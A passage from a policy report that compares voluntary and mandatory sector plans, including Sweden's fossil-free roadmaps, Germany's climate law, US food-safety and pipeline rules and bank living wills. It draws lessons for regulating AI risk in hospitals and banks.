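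Each firm does best by doing the opposite of the other. If its rival does nothing, a firm gets $84 by cutting and $64 by doing nothing. If its rival cuts, it gets $100 by doing nothing and $96 by cutting. So one firm makes all the cuts and the target is met, but at a higher total cost than if they had shared the work. With a tougher target of 12 units, another possible outcome is that neither firm acts. Segerson and Miceli also found that free riding can make an agreement less likely.

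Free riding would do more damage in hospitals than in this pollution example. The pollution regulator cares about the total, so one firm's extra cuts make up for another's inaction. But one hospital's extra allergy checks don't help patients at a hospital that skips them, and a plan that reports an industry average could hide the skipped checks. The free riders may well be small. Dawson and Segerson quote a European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations.

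The model also omits reputation, which could make firms do more than it predicts. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, models a firm that improves its products to build a good name with customers over repeated sales, and notes that firms in voluntary agreements often go beyond the legal standard. The chemical industry had a similar motive for its Responsible Care programme, which followed the Bhopal disaster. Reputation should motivate firms more when customers use the AI directly, as with a bank's chatbot, than when they never see it, as with software in a grid control room.

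Liability and insurance can also raise the level of safeguards without any threat of a new rule. A patient harmed by a missing allergy may be able to sue whether or not a plan exists, and an insurer could demand pharmacist checks as a condition of cover. A plan that merely recorded what courts and insurers already required would look more effective than it was. Liability could make a plan worse, since a lawyer who expects claimants to quote it in court has reason to keep it vague.

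The model also assumes that everyone knows how much safety a unit of safeguard provides, but with AI they often don't. A tired pharmacist who checks hundreds of fluent summaries may miss the same omissions as the doctor, in which case a plan of 0.40 provides much less safety than expected.

### Evidence from American companies

*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong regulatory threat. The Clean Power Plan, a US rule on carbon dioxide from power stations, allows a rough test. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed it in June 2014 and issued the final version in August 2015. Lawsuits and a change of president kept it from taking effect, so companies that responded to it were responding to a threat.

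Lily Hsueh of Arizona State University studied the world's 500 largest companies from 2011 to 2015, using their carbon-reporting scores from a non-profit then called the Carbon Disclosure Project. According to her summary in The Regulatory Review, *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action*, American and foreign companies scored about equally until 2013, but American scores rose more sharply in 2014. After the rule was introduced, American companies with a manager responsible for climate were about twice as likely to take part. Among companies that reported, those with such a manager scored nearly 14 points higher out of 100 than those without, an effect associated with the rule.

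*Online Appendix for 'Voluntary Climate Action and Credible Regulatory Threat'* (Hsueh, 2019) lists controls for company size, natural gas prices and market pressures in each sector. But most large companies don't run power stations, so the rule threatened them only as a sign of what might come next. Other changes in American politics or investor opinion during those two years could explain part of the difference.

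The larger problem is that the study measured disclosure, which costs companies less than cutting emissions. Her later paper on S&P 500 companies, *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* (2022), examines emissions themselves and finds mixed results. Basic transparency went with lower emissions intensity on one measure, but total emissions rose at companies that had adopted carbon management without taking more advanced steps such as an outside audit. Companies in consumer-oriented sectors disclosed a great deal whatever their emissions were, which the paper calls "cheap talk". In high-emitting sectors, companies that were already efficient used disclosure to advertise it. Firms could easily respond to an AI plan similarly, by publishing inventories and policies while changing little about how staff use the systems.

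Disclosure also continued after the threat faded. Hsueh expected the Trump administration's weaker replacement, proposed in 2018, to hamper voluntary action. Yet close to two-thirds of S&P 500 companies were disclosing by 2023, according to ASU News' *Contrary to popular belief, corporations often proactively address climate issues* (2025). In the interview, she points to continuing pressure from investors, customers and employees, and to stricter reporting rules in Europe. That fits the view that reputation and foreign law can sustain voluntary action when p falls at home, at least when the action is as cheap as disclosure.

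Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through on that commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. This agrees with the penalty arithmetic, in which a higher chance of detection has the same effect as a larger fine.

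Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, which fits poorly with the bargaining model. The finding may not carry over completely, because threatening a facility with sanctions is different from threatening an industry with a new rule. Still, a government may need a threat to get a demanding plan out of an industry, and firms that signed under pressure may feel less bound by it. The government would then need inspections to make up for the weaker commitment.

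Short and Toffel found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, and concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. A health regulator with few inspectors should send them first to the hospitals with the worst records, even if those hospitals have signed a good plan.

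## What did climate roadmaps achieve?

Governments have tried sector plans in climate policy. Sweden invited industries to write their own, German law required ministries to write them, and French law required industry and government to write them together. Sweden's roadmaps described the obstacles industries faced well, but there is little evidence that they cut emissions. Germany's legal duty was stronger because environmental groups could enforce it in court, but it ended when parliament changed the law.

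### Sweden's invitation to industry

The Swedish government launched Fossil Free Sweden in 2016, soon after the Paris climate conference, and appointed a national coordinator to lead it. Fossil Free Sweden asked industries to show how they could become more competitive by giving up fossil fuels. By 2020, 22 industries, ranging from steelmaking to ski resorts, had written roadmaps, and the chemical industry has since added a 23rd. The roadmaps cover more than 70% of the country's emissions, according to *Politics and Governance of Sweden’s Transformation toward a Fossil-Free Welfare State* (Bäckstrand, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024).

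A trade body led the drafting in most industries, and a group of companies or a single company led it in others. Fossil Free Sweden proposed a working process and set criteria for quality and concreteness. It wanted drafters to hold open seminars and workshops, and encouraged them to consult trade unions, customers, researchers and environmental organisations. But each industry owns its roadmap and is responsible for its targets. The scheme was voluntary, so no outside body could reject a weak roadmap or penalise an industry that missed its targets.

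A roadmap had to explain how the industry could become fossil free or climate neutral by 2045, the year by which Sweden aims to reach net-zero emissions. It also set out what the industry would do and what it wanted from the state. The roadmaps contained more than 350 requests to the state, or about 16 each, according to Fossil Free Sweden's *Roadmaps for fossil free competitiveness* (2021), the first follow-up report. Fossil Free Sweden cut these to 54 priorities so that politicians would know where to start.

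It makes sense to put commitments and requests in the same document because an industry may need the state's help to meet its commitments. A steelmaker that replaces coal with hydrogen, for example, needs far more electricity, and it depends on the state to approve the power lines. But the arrangement also lets an industry blame any missed target on a request that the state didn't grant.

The 2021 follow-up did not grade the industries because Fossil Free Sweden thought it was too early. Many of the targets were for 2045, and only a few industries had set any for before 2025. The industries described what they had done by listing examples, so most of the evidence about their performance came from the same groups that had drafted the roadmaps. Bäckstrand and colleagues found that the government did not systematically follow up the roadmaps and gave them very little attention in both of its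 four-year climate action plans.

Some of the progress reported in 2021 clearly had causes other than the roadmaps. Emissions from running Sweden's ski lifts and pistes fell by 38% between 2018 and 2020, but the ski industry only launched its roadmap in 2020. Digital consultancies cut their own emissions by more than 70% over the same period because their staff worked from home during the pandemic. The link to a roadmap is stronger in aviation. In 2019 the industry made one demonstration flight between Halmstad and Stockholm with 46% lower emissions per passenger kilometre than usual, which Fossil Free Sweden describes as a direct effect of the roadmap.

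### The cement roadmap

Cement shows how much a sector plan can depend on one decision. Sweden's only cement producer, Cementa, now operates under the name of its German parent, Heidelberg Materials. Its factory at Slite, on the island of Gotland, makes about three-quarters of the country's cement. Cement production accounts for about 4% of Sweden's greenhouse gas emissions, and much of this comes from the limestone itself, which releases carbon dioxide when heated. Cleaner fuel can't prevent those emissions, so the industry's plan relied on capturing and storing the gas.

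Cementa launched its roadmap in 2018. In June 2021 its parent company announced that it wanted to make Slite the world's first carbon-neutral cement factory by 2030, with equipment to capture up to 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Fossil Free Sweden reported this as progress, though the work had only reached a pilot study.

The measures Cementa had carried out were much smaller. The share of recycled fuel at Slite had risen from 59% to 69% since 2018. The company had also replaced some of its limestone with about 200,000 tonnes of slag from steelworks, which avoided about 60,000 tonnes of emissions, about one-thirtieth of what the capture plant was supposed to collect each year. Cementa asked the state for faster and more predictable permits and a stronger electricity supply to Gotland.

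Heidelberg has since suspended the project, according to the *Climate Policy Council Report 2026*. The Swedish Climate Policy Council, an independent expert body that assesses the government's climate policy every year, called the suspension unfortunate because the cement industry needs carbon capture to meet its targets.

The suspension also affects the plans of the concrete industry and the government, which both relied on Cementa's voluntary plan. Cement causes about 90% of concrete's climate impact, and the concrete industry promised in its roadmap to have climate-neutral concrete on the market by 2030. The government assumed in its latest emissions scenario that a large capture plant would open at Slite by the same year.

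Steel has made more progress. About 85% of the Swedish industry's emissions come from using coal to turn iron ore into iron. The steelmaker SSAB, the state-owned mining company LKAB and the energy company Vattenfall set up a project called Hybrit to use hydrogen instead. Its pilot plant started operating in 2020, and in October 2021 Volvo presented a vehicle made from Hybrit's steel. But the companies began building the plant with a government grant in 2018, the same year the industry launched its roadmap, so the roadmap can't have been the origin of the project, though it may have helped to attract political support.

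### Why the roadmaps seldom proposed selling less

The Swedish research institute RISE compared the roadmaps with what would be needed to limit global warming to 1.5 degrees. It sorted their measures into changes to production, such as a new fuel or raw material, and changes to consumption, such as selling a different service or using fewer materials. In *Innovation shows the way to the 1.5-degree target*, an undated RISE article about the analysis, the researchers say the roadmaps are generally very ambitious but contain fewer specific proposals on consumption than on production.

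The researchers give the construction industry as an example. Its roadmap concentrates on new technology, but Sweden could also meet some of its need for housing by making better use of existing floor space. They point out that such changes can be simpler than technical ones because they depend less on political decisions and long development programmes.

RISE gives no counts, and the article also advertises RISE's help to companies that want to fill the gaps it found. Still, the result is unsurprising given who drafted the roadmaps, since a trade body for builders is unlikely to recommend that the country build less. A sector plan for AI could have the same gap. Software suppliers and hospital managers who have already bought a system would probably propose better testing, staff training and monitoring, but would be less likely to propose that doctors keep writing certain summaries themselves.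 A government that wants drafters to consider this option may have to ask for it explicitly.

### Ambition and activity among the largest emitters

Companies' stated ambitions have been a poor guide to how active they are. *Beyond leaders and laggards* (Hellsmark, Andersson and Hedeler, 2026) studied the 20 Swedish companies with the largest emissions under the EU's emissions trading system. Together they produce about 28% of Sweden's greenhouse gas emissions.

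The researchers rated each company's climate targets as high, medium or low in ambition. To score high, a company generally needed targets that covered its suppliers and customers as well as its own operations, clear interim targets, and approval from the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate goals. Eleven companies scored high, five medium and four low. They measured each company's activity by the grants it had received from the Industry Leap and the Climate Leap, the government's two main funds for cutting industrial emissions. Between 2017 and 2024 the funds supported 97 projects involving these companies, at a cost of about SEK 5.9 billion.

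They found no clear link between ambition and activity. The table lists the six companies for which they give both a rating and an approximate sum.

| Company | Industry | Ambition of targets | Grants received (SEK million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKAB | Iron ore | Medium | 3,300 |
| Kubal | Aluminium | High | 70 |
| Borealis | Petrochemicals | Medium | 70 |
| Outokumpu | Stainless steel | High | 30 |
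| SMA Mineral | Lime | Medium | 0.1 |
| Renova | Waste | Low | 0.1 |

LKAB had only medium targets but received more than half of all the money. The oil refiner Preem, the metal powder maker Höganäs and the energy company E.ON had high ambitions but did comparatively little under the two programmes.

Hellsmark and colleagues also sorted the largest emitters by the role they played. Five companies were "transformative frontrunners" that were trying to change their main production processes. Two energy companies mostly built infrastructure for others to use. Eleven, more than half of the total, were "adaptive followers", which ran pilot projects and made smaller changes but had not committed to a full change. The last two were barely involved.

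Grants are an imperfect measure of activity. A company can invest its own money without applying for a grant, and a large grant may reflect the cost of a technology more than the company's effort. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that companies must also put substantial sums of their own into the projects. But they classed Heidelberg Materials as a frontrunner largely because of its carbon capture work at Slite, which the company has now suspended. Companies can win grants, complete studies and join partnerships for years without cutting the targeted emissions.

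The study rated companies' own targets and did not test the roadmaps directly, but it suggests that reviewers should be wary of judging a sector plan by how bold it sounds. For example, banks' testing budgets might be a better guide to what they will do than an AI plan in which every bank promises "trustworthy AI by 2030".

### Carbon prices, grants and the roadmaps

Swedish industry emitted 14.1 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024, 30% of the national total, according to the Swedish Climate Policy Council. Emissions were about 16 million tonnes in 2021, based on figures in Bäckstrand and colleagues, but the fall over those three years may also reflect lower output. The council reports that companies responsible for about 60% of industrial emissions are applying for permits or carrying out projects to convert their largest plants. If all goes to plan, industry would emit 5.9 million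 tonnes in 2045, but that scenario included the Slite project.

It is hard to say how much the roadmaps contributed, because the price of emitting carbon dioxide rose steeply while industries were writing them and carrying them out. Under the EU's trading system, large plants need an allowance for each tonne they emit. Svante Axelsson, the national coordinator, wrote in the 2021 follow-up that the price had risen from about SEK 50 a tonne to just over SEK 500 since the first roadmaps. Avoiding a tonne of emissions therefore saved a plant about ten times as much as before. Axelsson had every reason to praise the roadmaps, but he wrote that the importance of this increase "cannot be overestimated".

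Sweden has also taxed carbon since 1991 in activities outside the trading system, and its grants to industry grew over the same period. The government proposed SEK 909 million for the Industry Leap in 2022, SEK 600 million more than in 2019. It also began to guarantee bank loans for large green investments. Industries had asked for this kind of support, so the roadmaps may have indirectly led the government to provide it.

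A fair test of the roadmaps would need similar industries that faced the same prices and grants but had no roadmap. Sweden has few of these, because almost every large emitter belongs to an industry that wrote one. Researchers could instead compare Swedish cement or steel companies with those in other EU countries, which pay the same price for emission allowances, although national subsidies would still differ.

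The roadmaps have been more clearly useful for identifying obstacles. Across all 23 roadmaps, Fossil Free Sweden identified four main barriers: slow permits, electricity supply, a shortage of skilled workers, and the lack of long-term planning and shared financial risk. The Climate Policy Council agrees with this list. The government elected in 2022 worked to speed up permits by giving permit authorities more resources and starting an inquiry, which has proposed a single new permit agency.

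The same government was inconsistent on financial risk. It raised the average budget of the Industry Leap to SEK 1.7 billion a year, then proposed cutting it to just over SEK 0.6 billion for 2026. The loan guarantees ended on 1 January 2026, before the agency the government had asked to evaluate them had finished. The council warned that such changes made companies less willing to invest.

The roadmaps bound neither the state nor industry, and the clearest reversal was in transport. In 2021 Fossil Free Sweden ranked a requirement to blend biofuel into petrol and diesel first among the five most important decisions for the roadmaps. It expected the requirement to cut fossil emissions from transport fuel by about 60% by 2030 and to give refineries a predictable market. The government elected in 2022 lowered the requirement, and Bäckstrand and colleagues report a forecast that this would raise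 Sweden's emissions by about 10% in 2024.

Companies in transport and industry that had already committed to cutting emissions criticised this change. Creating corporate support for regulation may be an underrated benefit of asking industries to plan. A refinery that has invested in biofuel equipment has a reason to lobby for strict rules, because weaker ones reduce the value of its investment. Similarly, a hospital group that has paid for careful testing of its AI might want the law to require the same of its competitors.

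*The State and Collaborative Climate Governance* (Bäckstrand, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) concludes from Sweden's experience as a whole that voluntary cooperation helped companies and cities build relationships and exchange knowledge, but was unlikely to reduce emissions much by itself. It also left room for greenwashing, because participants set such different kinds of target that nobody could easily compare them. The researchers argue that such cooperation is no substitute for regulation.

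### Germany's duty on ministries

Germany's Climate Protection Act gave each sector, including transport and buildings, an annual emissions budget. If a sector exceeded its budget, the responsible ministry had to propose an immediate programme of measures to bring it back within the limit, and the cabinet had to adopt one. Carmakers and property owners had no duty to plan.

Germany's transport sector exceeded its emissions budget by 2 million tonnes in 2021, according to the government's 2023 climate programme, published by the Bundestag. The transport ministry submitted its proposals in July 2022, and the Council of Experts on Climate Change reviewed them along with a programme for buildings. According to Technopolis Group's *Review Report on the Immediate Climate Action Programs 2022* (2022), the council first compared the promised cuts with the legally required path, then examined how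 the ministries had calculated them, and finally considered how likely the cuts were.

This review was much more demanding than any that a Swedish roadmap received. The experts were legally required to carry it out and had a number to compare the plan with. Clean Energy Wire's *Court ruling requires German govt to present climate action programmes* reports that they found the transport proposals insufficient to meet the sector's future targets. But they had no power to make the ministry write a better plan, and in 2022 transport exceeded its budget by 9 million tonnes, more than four times the previous year's excess.

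The cabinet never adopted an immediate programme for transport. In 2023 it adopted a climate programme for the whole economy instead. Two environmental associations, one of them Friends of the Earth Germany, sued the government. On 30 November 2023 the Oberverwaltungsgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, a higher administrative court, ordered the government to adopt an immediate programme for transport and buildings. The programme's measures had to keep both sectors within their emissions budgets in every year from 2024 to 2030, and the government had to take proper account of the experts' findings. The court permitted an appeal against its ruling.

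The government argued that its 2023 programme was already sufficient. The court disagreed because the law required each failing sector to be put right separately and quickly, and the programme only assessed whether Germany would meet its 2030 targets across all sectors and years combined. *Gerichtsverfahren gegen die Bundesregierung zum Klimaschutz*, a parliamentary question from the conservative opposition, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, summarises this reasoning.

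In 2024 parliament amended the law. Under the new version, the government has to act if official projections show two years in a row that Germany's total emissions up to 2030 will be too high. The whole government then decides where to make the cuts, and an overshoot in transport no longer obliges the transport ministry to produce a programme. The governing coalition had planned this change before it lost in court, so the amendment was not simply a response to the ruling. But it did allow the sort of calculation that the court had rejected.

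A reasonable argument for the amendment is that emissions should be cut where this costs least, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a power station. The argument against it is that no single minister now has to answer for a sector that misses its emissions budget. The old duty mattered most in transport, because it required measures that drivers might resent.

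Of the plans considered so far, Germany's came closest to passing the tests for an outside reviewer and for a consequence. The trigger was automatic, independent experts assessed the plan, and private associations could ask a court to enforce the duty. But 16 months passed between the ministry's proposals and the judgment, and the sector's record worsened in the meantime. A future AI law that required a health ministry to respond to a rise in AI-related injuries could face the same delay, so it would probably need interim measures that apply while the plan is under review or in court.

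The German government also found it easier to change the law than to obey it. It had the parliamentary majority this required, whereas President Trump needed only his signature to end the American AI assessments.

### France's joint roadmaps

Article 301 of France's climate and resilience law of August 2021 requires industry representatives and the government to write a roadmap together for each sector with high emissions. This fixes one weakness of the Swedish scheme, because the state helps write the requests it will later have to answer.

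However, once ministers have negotiated a text with an industry, they can hardly review it independently. Germany gave the review to experts who had not written the programme. A government that wants to draft an AI plan with banks or hospitals should likewise leave the approval to someone else.

### From tonnes to AI risk

Climate plans can be judged against a common unit, a baseline and an agreed end point. For AI risk, all three are usually missing.

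| | A cement factory's emissions | A hospital's AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Missed allergies, delayed treatment and leaked records, with no common measure |
| Baseline | Emissions in an earlier year | Errors made before the hospital used AI, which it may never have counted |
| End point | Net zero by 2045 | No agreed level of acceptable error |

Because emissions are measured in a common unit, German experts could say that the transport proposals fell short, and the government could argue that cuts in one sector made up for an overshoot in another. Neither step works for AI risk, which has no common unit. A bank that sorts fraud alerts more accurately does nothing for a patient whose allergy is missing from a summary. A national total of AI risk would be meaningless, so a government can't do what Germany did for emissions and replace separate sector plans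 with one overall target.

The lack of a baseline makes progress hard to recognise. Suppose AI summaries leave out an allergy in one record per thousand. Patients are safer if doctors' own summaries used to leave one out in two records per thousand, but if doctors did so in only one record per five thousand, omissions have become five times as common. A hospital that never counted its doctors' omissions can't tell which is true. Sweden and Germany started their plans with decades of emissions data, while the first year of a sector plan for AI may have to be spent measuring how well people did the work before AI.

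An end point is even harder to set, because it depends on a judgement about benefits. Sweden wants industrial emissions to approach zero, and nobody values the emissions themselves. But few hospitals want to stop using AI, and a target of zero errors might rule out a system that makes fewer errors than its users do. Someone would have to decide how many errors are acceptable in return for the time saved, and an industry should not make that decision alone.

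Even with a good unit, climate plans often depended on what the drafter chose to count. The ski resorts' 38% cut covered lifts and pistes but left out guests' journeys, which have a larger effect on the climate. Heidelberg Materials and Outokumpu set their 2030 targets per tonne of product, so their total emissions could rise if they sold more. Similarly, a hospital group using AI might halve its rate of missed allergies from 1 to 0.5 per thousand summaries while increasing the number of summaries from 100,000 to 300,000 a year. The number of missed allergies would then rise from 100 to 150. An AI plan should therefore report both the rate and the total.

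These problems are smaller for narrow tasks. Missed allergies, wrongly blocked payments and false alarms in a control room can all be counted, and each can have its own baseline and target. A sector plan could contain perhaps a dozen such measures and list the risks that can't yet be measured. It would be far less tidy than an emissions line falling towards zero in 2045, but a reviewer could check it.

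Distant targets are also almost useless for AI, because suppliers replace their models so often. A cement company can plan for decades around one technology, since the chemistry of limestone will not change by 2045. The frequent changes in AI are a reason to copy the annual reports of Sweden's Climate Policy Council. The council has eight expert members and a secretariat of four, so a similar reviewer for AI need not be expensive. However, the council assesses the government's policy, and an AI equivalent would also need the right to see how individual deployers were performing.

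The Swedish practice of pairing commitments with requests to government would also work well in AI risk plans. Hospitals can't test an AI system properly if the supplier won't tell them when it has changed the model, and banks may need legal permission to share reports of failures with one another. A plan could alert a government to such obstacles. To limit excuses, it should separate what firms will do in any case from what they will do only if the state acts, and give a date for each.

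The largest difference between Sweden's climate roadmaps and AI plans may be the carbon price. A Swedish cement company that ignored its roadmap would still face a cost for every tonne it emitted, and that cost rose tenfold in a few years. No comparable charge applies to each error by an AI system, and lawsuits are a weaker incentive because many patients never find out about a mistake. Most AI plans would therefore have to supply a strong financial incentive themselves.

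## Do legal duties to plan reduce harm?

Management-based laws require many American firms to write safety plans, whereas Swedish industries were free to ignore their climate roadmaps. Studies of some of these laws found that factories released fewer toxic chemicals and juice made fewer people ill, but the results for meat and gas pipelines are much harder to interpret. Each firm wrote its own plan under these laws, so the findings are a better guide to a plan for one hospital than to a plan for all hospitals.

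### Toxic chemicals in 14 states

In the early 1990s, 14 states required factories to plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production processes and set goals and procedures, but it could decide what those were. For example, a firm that cleaned metal parts with a toxic solvent had to look for alternatives, but could then decide to keep using it.

Only some states required manufacturing plants to plan, so Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could compare the change in toxic releases at plants that had to plan with the change at plants that didn't. The study covered just over 31,000 plants. Without the second group, a nationwide fall in releases would have looked like an effect of the laws. Releases fell further at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source.

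Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reports Bennear's finding that facilities under state laws requiring them to plan cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable facilities elsewhere. This advantage seems to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law.

Coglianese and Nash's account of why planning works may also explain why the effect faded. Some changes save a firm money and reduce pollution, but looking for them takes time, so managers may not do it until a law requires it. They then make the changes that save money, which leaves fewer to find the next time they plan. The effect of AI plans might fade more slowly, because each new model that a supplier installs creates new faults and perhaps new cheap ways to fix them.

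Bennear's comparison is the strongest evidence here that a duty to plan can change what firms do, but it has two weaknesses. First, states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may also have been getting tougher on pollution in other ways. Second, factories report their own releases to the federal database she used, the Toxics Release Inventory, and a pound of a mildly toxic chemical counts as much as a pound of a deadly one. A factory that merely used a chemical didn't have to report it if it used 10,000 pounds or less in a year, so cutting its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 could erase its whole reported release. Bennear checked whether plants with a duty to plan reported fewer chemicals and didn't find that they did.

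According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring could also raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures. Reports of AI errors would have the same problem. A hospital that starts looking for missing allergies will report more of them, and may appear more dangerous than one that never looks.

Other programmes that tried to improve firms' management did less well. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary scheme for metal finishers, launched in 1998, in which more than 300 firms reduced their environmental impact compared with 1992, but many of the improvements came before the scheme began. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved greatly under another programme, but the researchers who studied it credited much of this to the inspections and enforcement that accompanied the programme's goals.

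Enforcement may also lead a firm to take planning seriously. In *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Coglianese and Nash describe a thorough environmental management system built by Louisiana-Pacific, a maker of building products. The company built it after the Environmental Protection Agency had sued it and begun a criminal investigation into whether managers had tampered with pollution controls. Coglianese and Nash warn that other firms, if simply told to adopt such a system, might choose trivial goals or treat it as paperwork.

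### Juice, meat and oysters

The plans US law requires of food companies follow a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). For each step where it can control contamination, a company sets a limit and keeps records showing that it stayed within that limit. At a juice factory, one such step might be heating the juice to a certain temperature for a certain time.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this method to juice in *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (2001). Just Food reported that processors also had to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbes 100,000-fold. Juice that might contain a million of these microbes per bottle before treatment could contain no more than ten afterward.

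The FDA's juice HACCP rule appears to have reduced illness. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) uses national data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in illness from juice with the change in a comparison group. It estimates that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared well with its cost.

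It is less clear that the planning itself reduced harm. Just Food quotes the food processors' trade association, which pointed out that a 100,000-fold reduction would clearly require pasteurisation or an equivalent treatment. Unusually for an industry body, the association had wanted a prescriptive rule requiring such treatment for all juice, which it thought would do more than HACCP alone. The FDA had also introduced warning labels for untreated juice in 1998, which may have changed what people bought during the years of the study.

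The Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) issued a similar rule for meat and poultry earlier, in *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996). FSIS inspectors check that a company's safety system works rather than inspecting every piece of meat, according to a report by the Consumer Federation of America (CFA 2015). The agency also sets contamination limits and takes samples.

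In *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) looked for an effect on health. They examined 27,790 hospital admissions involving *Salmonella* among Americans aged 65 or over between 1991 and 2004, and expected the rate to fall faster after the rule took effect in 1997. Overall, the rate fell about 5% a year both before and after, but the decline sped up on the Pacific coast and stopped in part of the South.

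That disappointing result doesn't prove that the plans failed. The study had no comparison group, so admissions might have risen without the rule, and small plants had until 2000 to comply. In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 650,000 government samples taken between 2000 and 2018. They found that *Salmonella* contamination fell overall, though the trend varied by product and period, and they could not identify the cause.

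Critics of stricter limits argued in WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness?* that contamination of chickens had fallen by about 60% since HACCP began, but the rate of human infection had not changed. FSIS replied that an increase in illness from one food can hide a decrease from another. The agency probably had a point, because large outbreaks from raw produce and peanut butter in 2008 and 2009 helped push *Salmonella* infections up (Louis, Weller and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades*). The latest data still show no detectable change in *Salmonella* infections, although newer diagnostic tests find cases that laboratories used to miss.

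*History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* cites a much more favourable Department of Agriculture estimate, that HACCP had cut American foodborne illness by 20% by 2003. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the hospital data, at least for *Salmonella*. The meat rule, including its limits and sampling, probably contributed to cleaner meat. How much the plans themselves added is unknown, partly because companies also had commercial reasons to improve. Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, treat the safety of American meat as a product of both regulation and managers' own decisions.

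Requiring a plan doesn't help when a firm has no effective precaution to put in it, as happened with raw oysters. In the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critic of the FDA argues that HACCP could not work for seafood served raw, because processors had no step at which they could remove the contamination. Illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011. The critic opposes making every food company use HACCP, and warmer seas or better reporting might also explain some of the rise, but the basic argument is sound. Ordering a hospital to plan for a certain kind of AI error likewise won't produce a remedy if nobody knows how to prevent that error.

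### Gas pipelines

Since 2004, companies that run large natural gas pipelines have had to write "integrity management" programmes for the stretches that pass through populated areas. The company must identify those stretches, work out what could make them fail, inspect the pipe, repair the defects it finds, and repeat the inspection at least every seven years.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate pipelines, reviewed the first decade of the integrity management rule in *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015). Across the whole network, significant incidents averaged 0.13 per 1,000 miles a year in the ten years before the rule and 0.19 in the ten years after. This comparison makes the rule look worse than it should, because the rate had been rising since 1994 and levelled off after 2004,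 and the rule covered only about 7% of the mileage. Changing prices may also have affected which incidents counted as significant, since the definition depends partly on cost.

Comparing pipelines inside and outside the programmes is more useful. The NTSB found that corrosion and faulty pipe or welds caused 12% of incidents on covered pipelines and 28% on the rest. It concluded that the programmes had kept such failures low, but found no evidence that incidents on covered pipelines had declined overall. The rates below, calculated from the NTSB's counts of incidents and mileage, cast some doubt on whether the programmes kept such failures low.

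| Cause of incident, 2010–2013 | Covered pipelines (incidents per 1,000 miles a year) | Other pipelines (incidents per 1,000 miles a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion or faulty pipe and welds | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Everything else | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Corrosion and faulty pipe caused a low share of incidents on covered pipelines partly because other incidents were so common there. Per mile, the rate of incidents from these two causes was only about a quarter lower than on pipelines that weren't covered. That lower rate is based on five incidents in four years, and two more would have eliminated the difference.

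Digging and equipment failures caused almost half of the incidents on covered pipelines. Some of the excess in reported incidents is unsurprising, because an accident in a town is more likely to do enough damage to be reported. But companies had concentrated on defects that their inspection tools could find, and a tool that measures pipe thickness can't predict where a builder will dig. Resources' *A Retrospective Look at the 2009 PHMSA Gas Distribution Rule* reports that the effectiveness of a later rule for local gas networks also varied greatly depending on whether digging was involved, though the study did not test cause and effect. Hospitals could make the same mistake with AI by measuring what is easy to test, such as spelling or response time, and neglecting how doctors use its summaries when tired.

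A pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, in September 2010 showed how a company can follow its plan and still miss the danger. The pipe had a badly welded seam from 1956. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company's records of the pipe were wrong, so the company did not identify manufacturing defects as a threat in its risk assessment. It therefore inspected the pipe in 2009 with a method that can detect corrosion but not a bad weld. The pipe burst the next year, and the fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes.

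California's regulator failed to notice the flaws in the company's programme. The NTSB also criticised the checklist that state and federal inspectors used. In 2014 there were 475 such inspectors for about 298,000 miles of pipeline. To catch this error, an inspector would have had to doubt the records the plan was based on.

A company can also leave a risk out of its plan. When a pipeline ruptured near Palm City, Florida, in 2009, the operator had not included that section in its programme. Federal officials later found that it should have, because a high school was nearby. A reviewer who reads only the plan will not see such an omission. A hospital's AI plan could have the same gap if the hospital could decide which of its software counts as AI.

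### Living wills for banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large American banks to file resolution plans, often called living wills, for their own orderly failure. Congress passed the act after the 2008 collapse of Lehman Brothers spread panic through the financial system. Each bank writes its own plan, and two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), review it.

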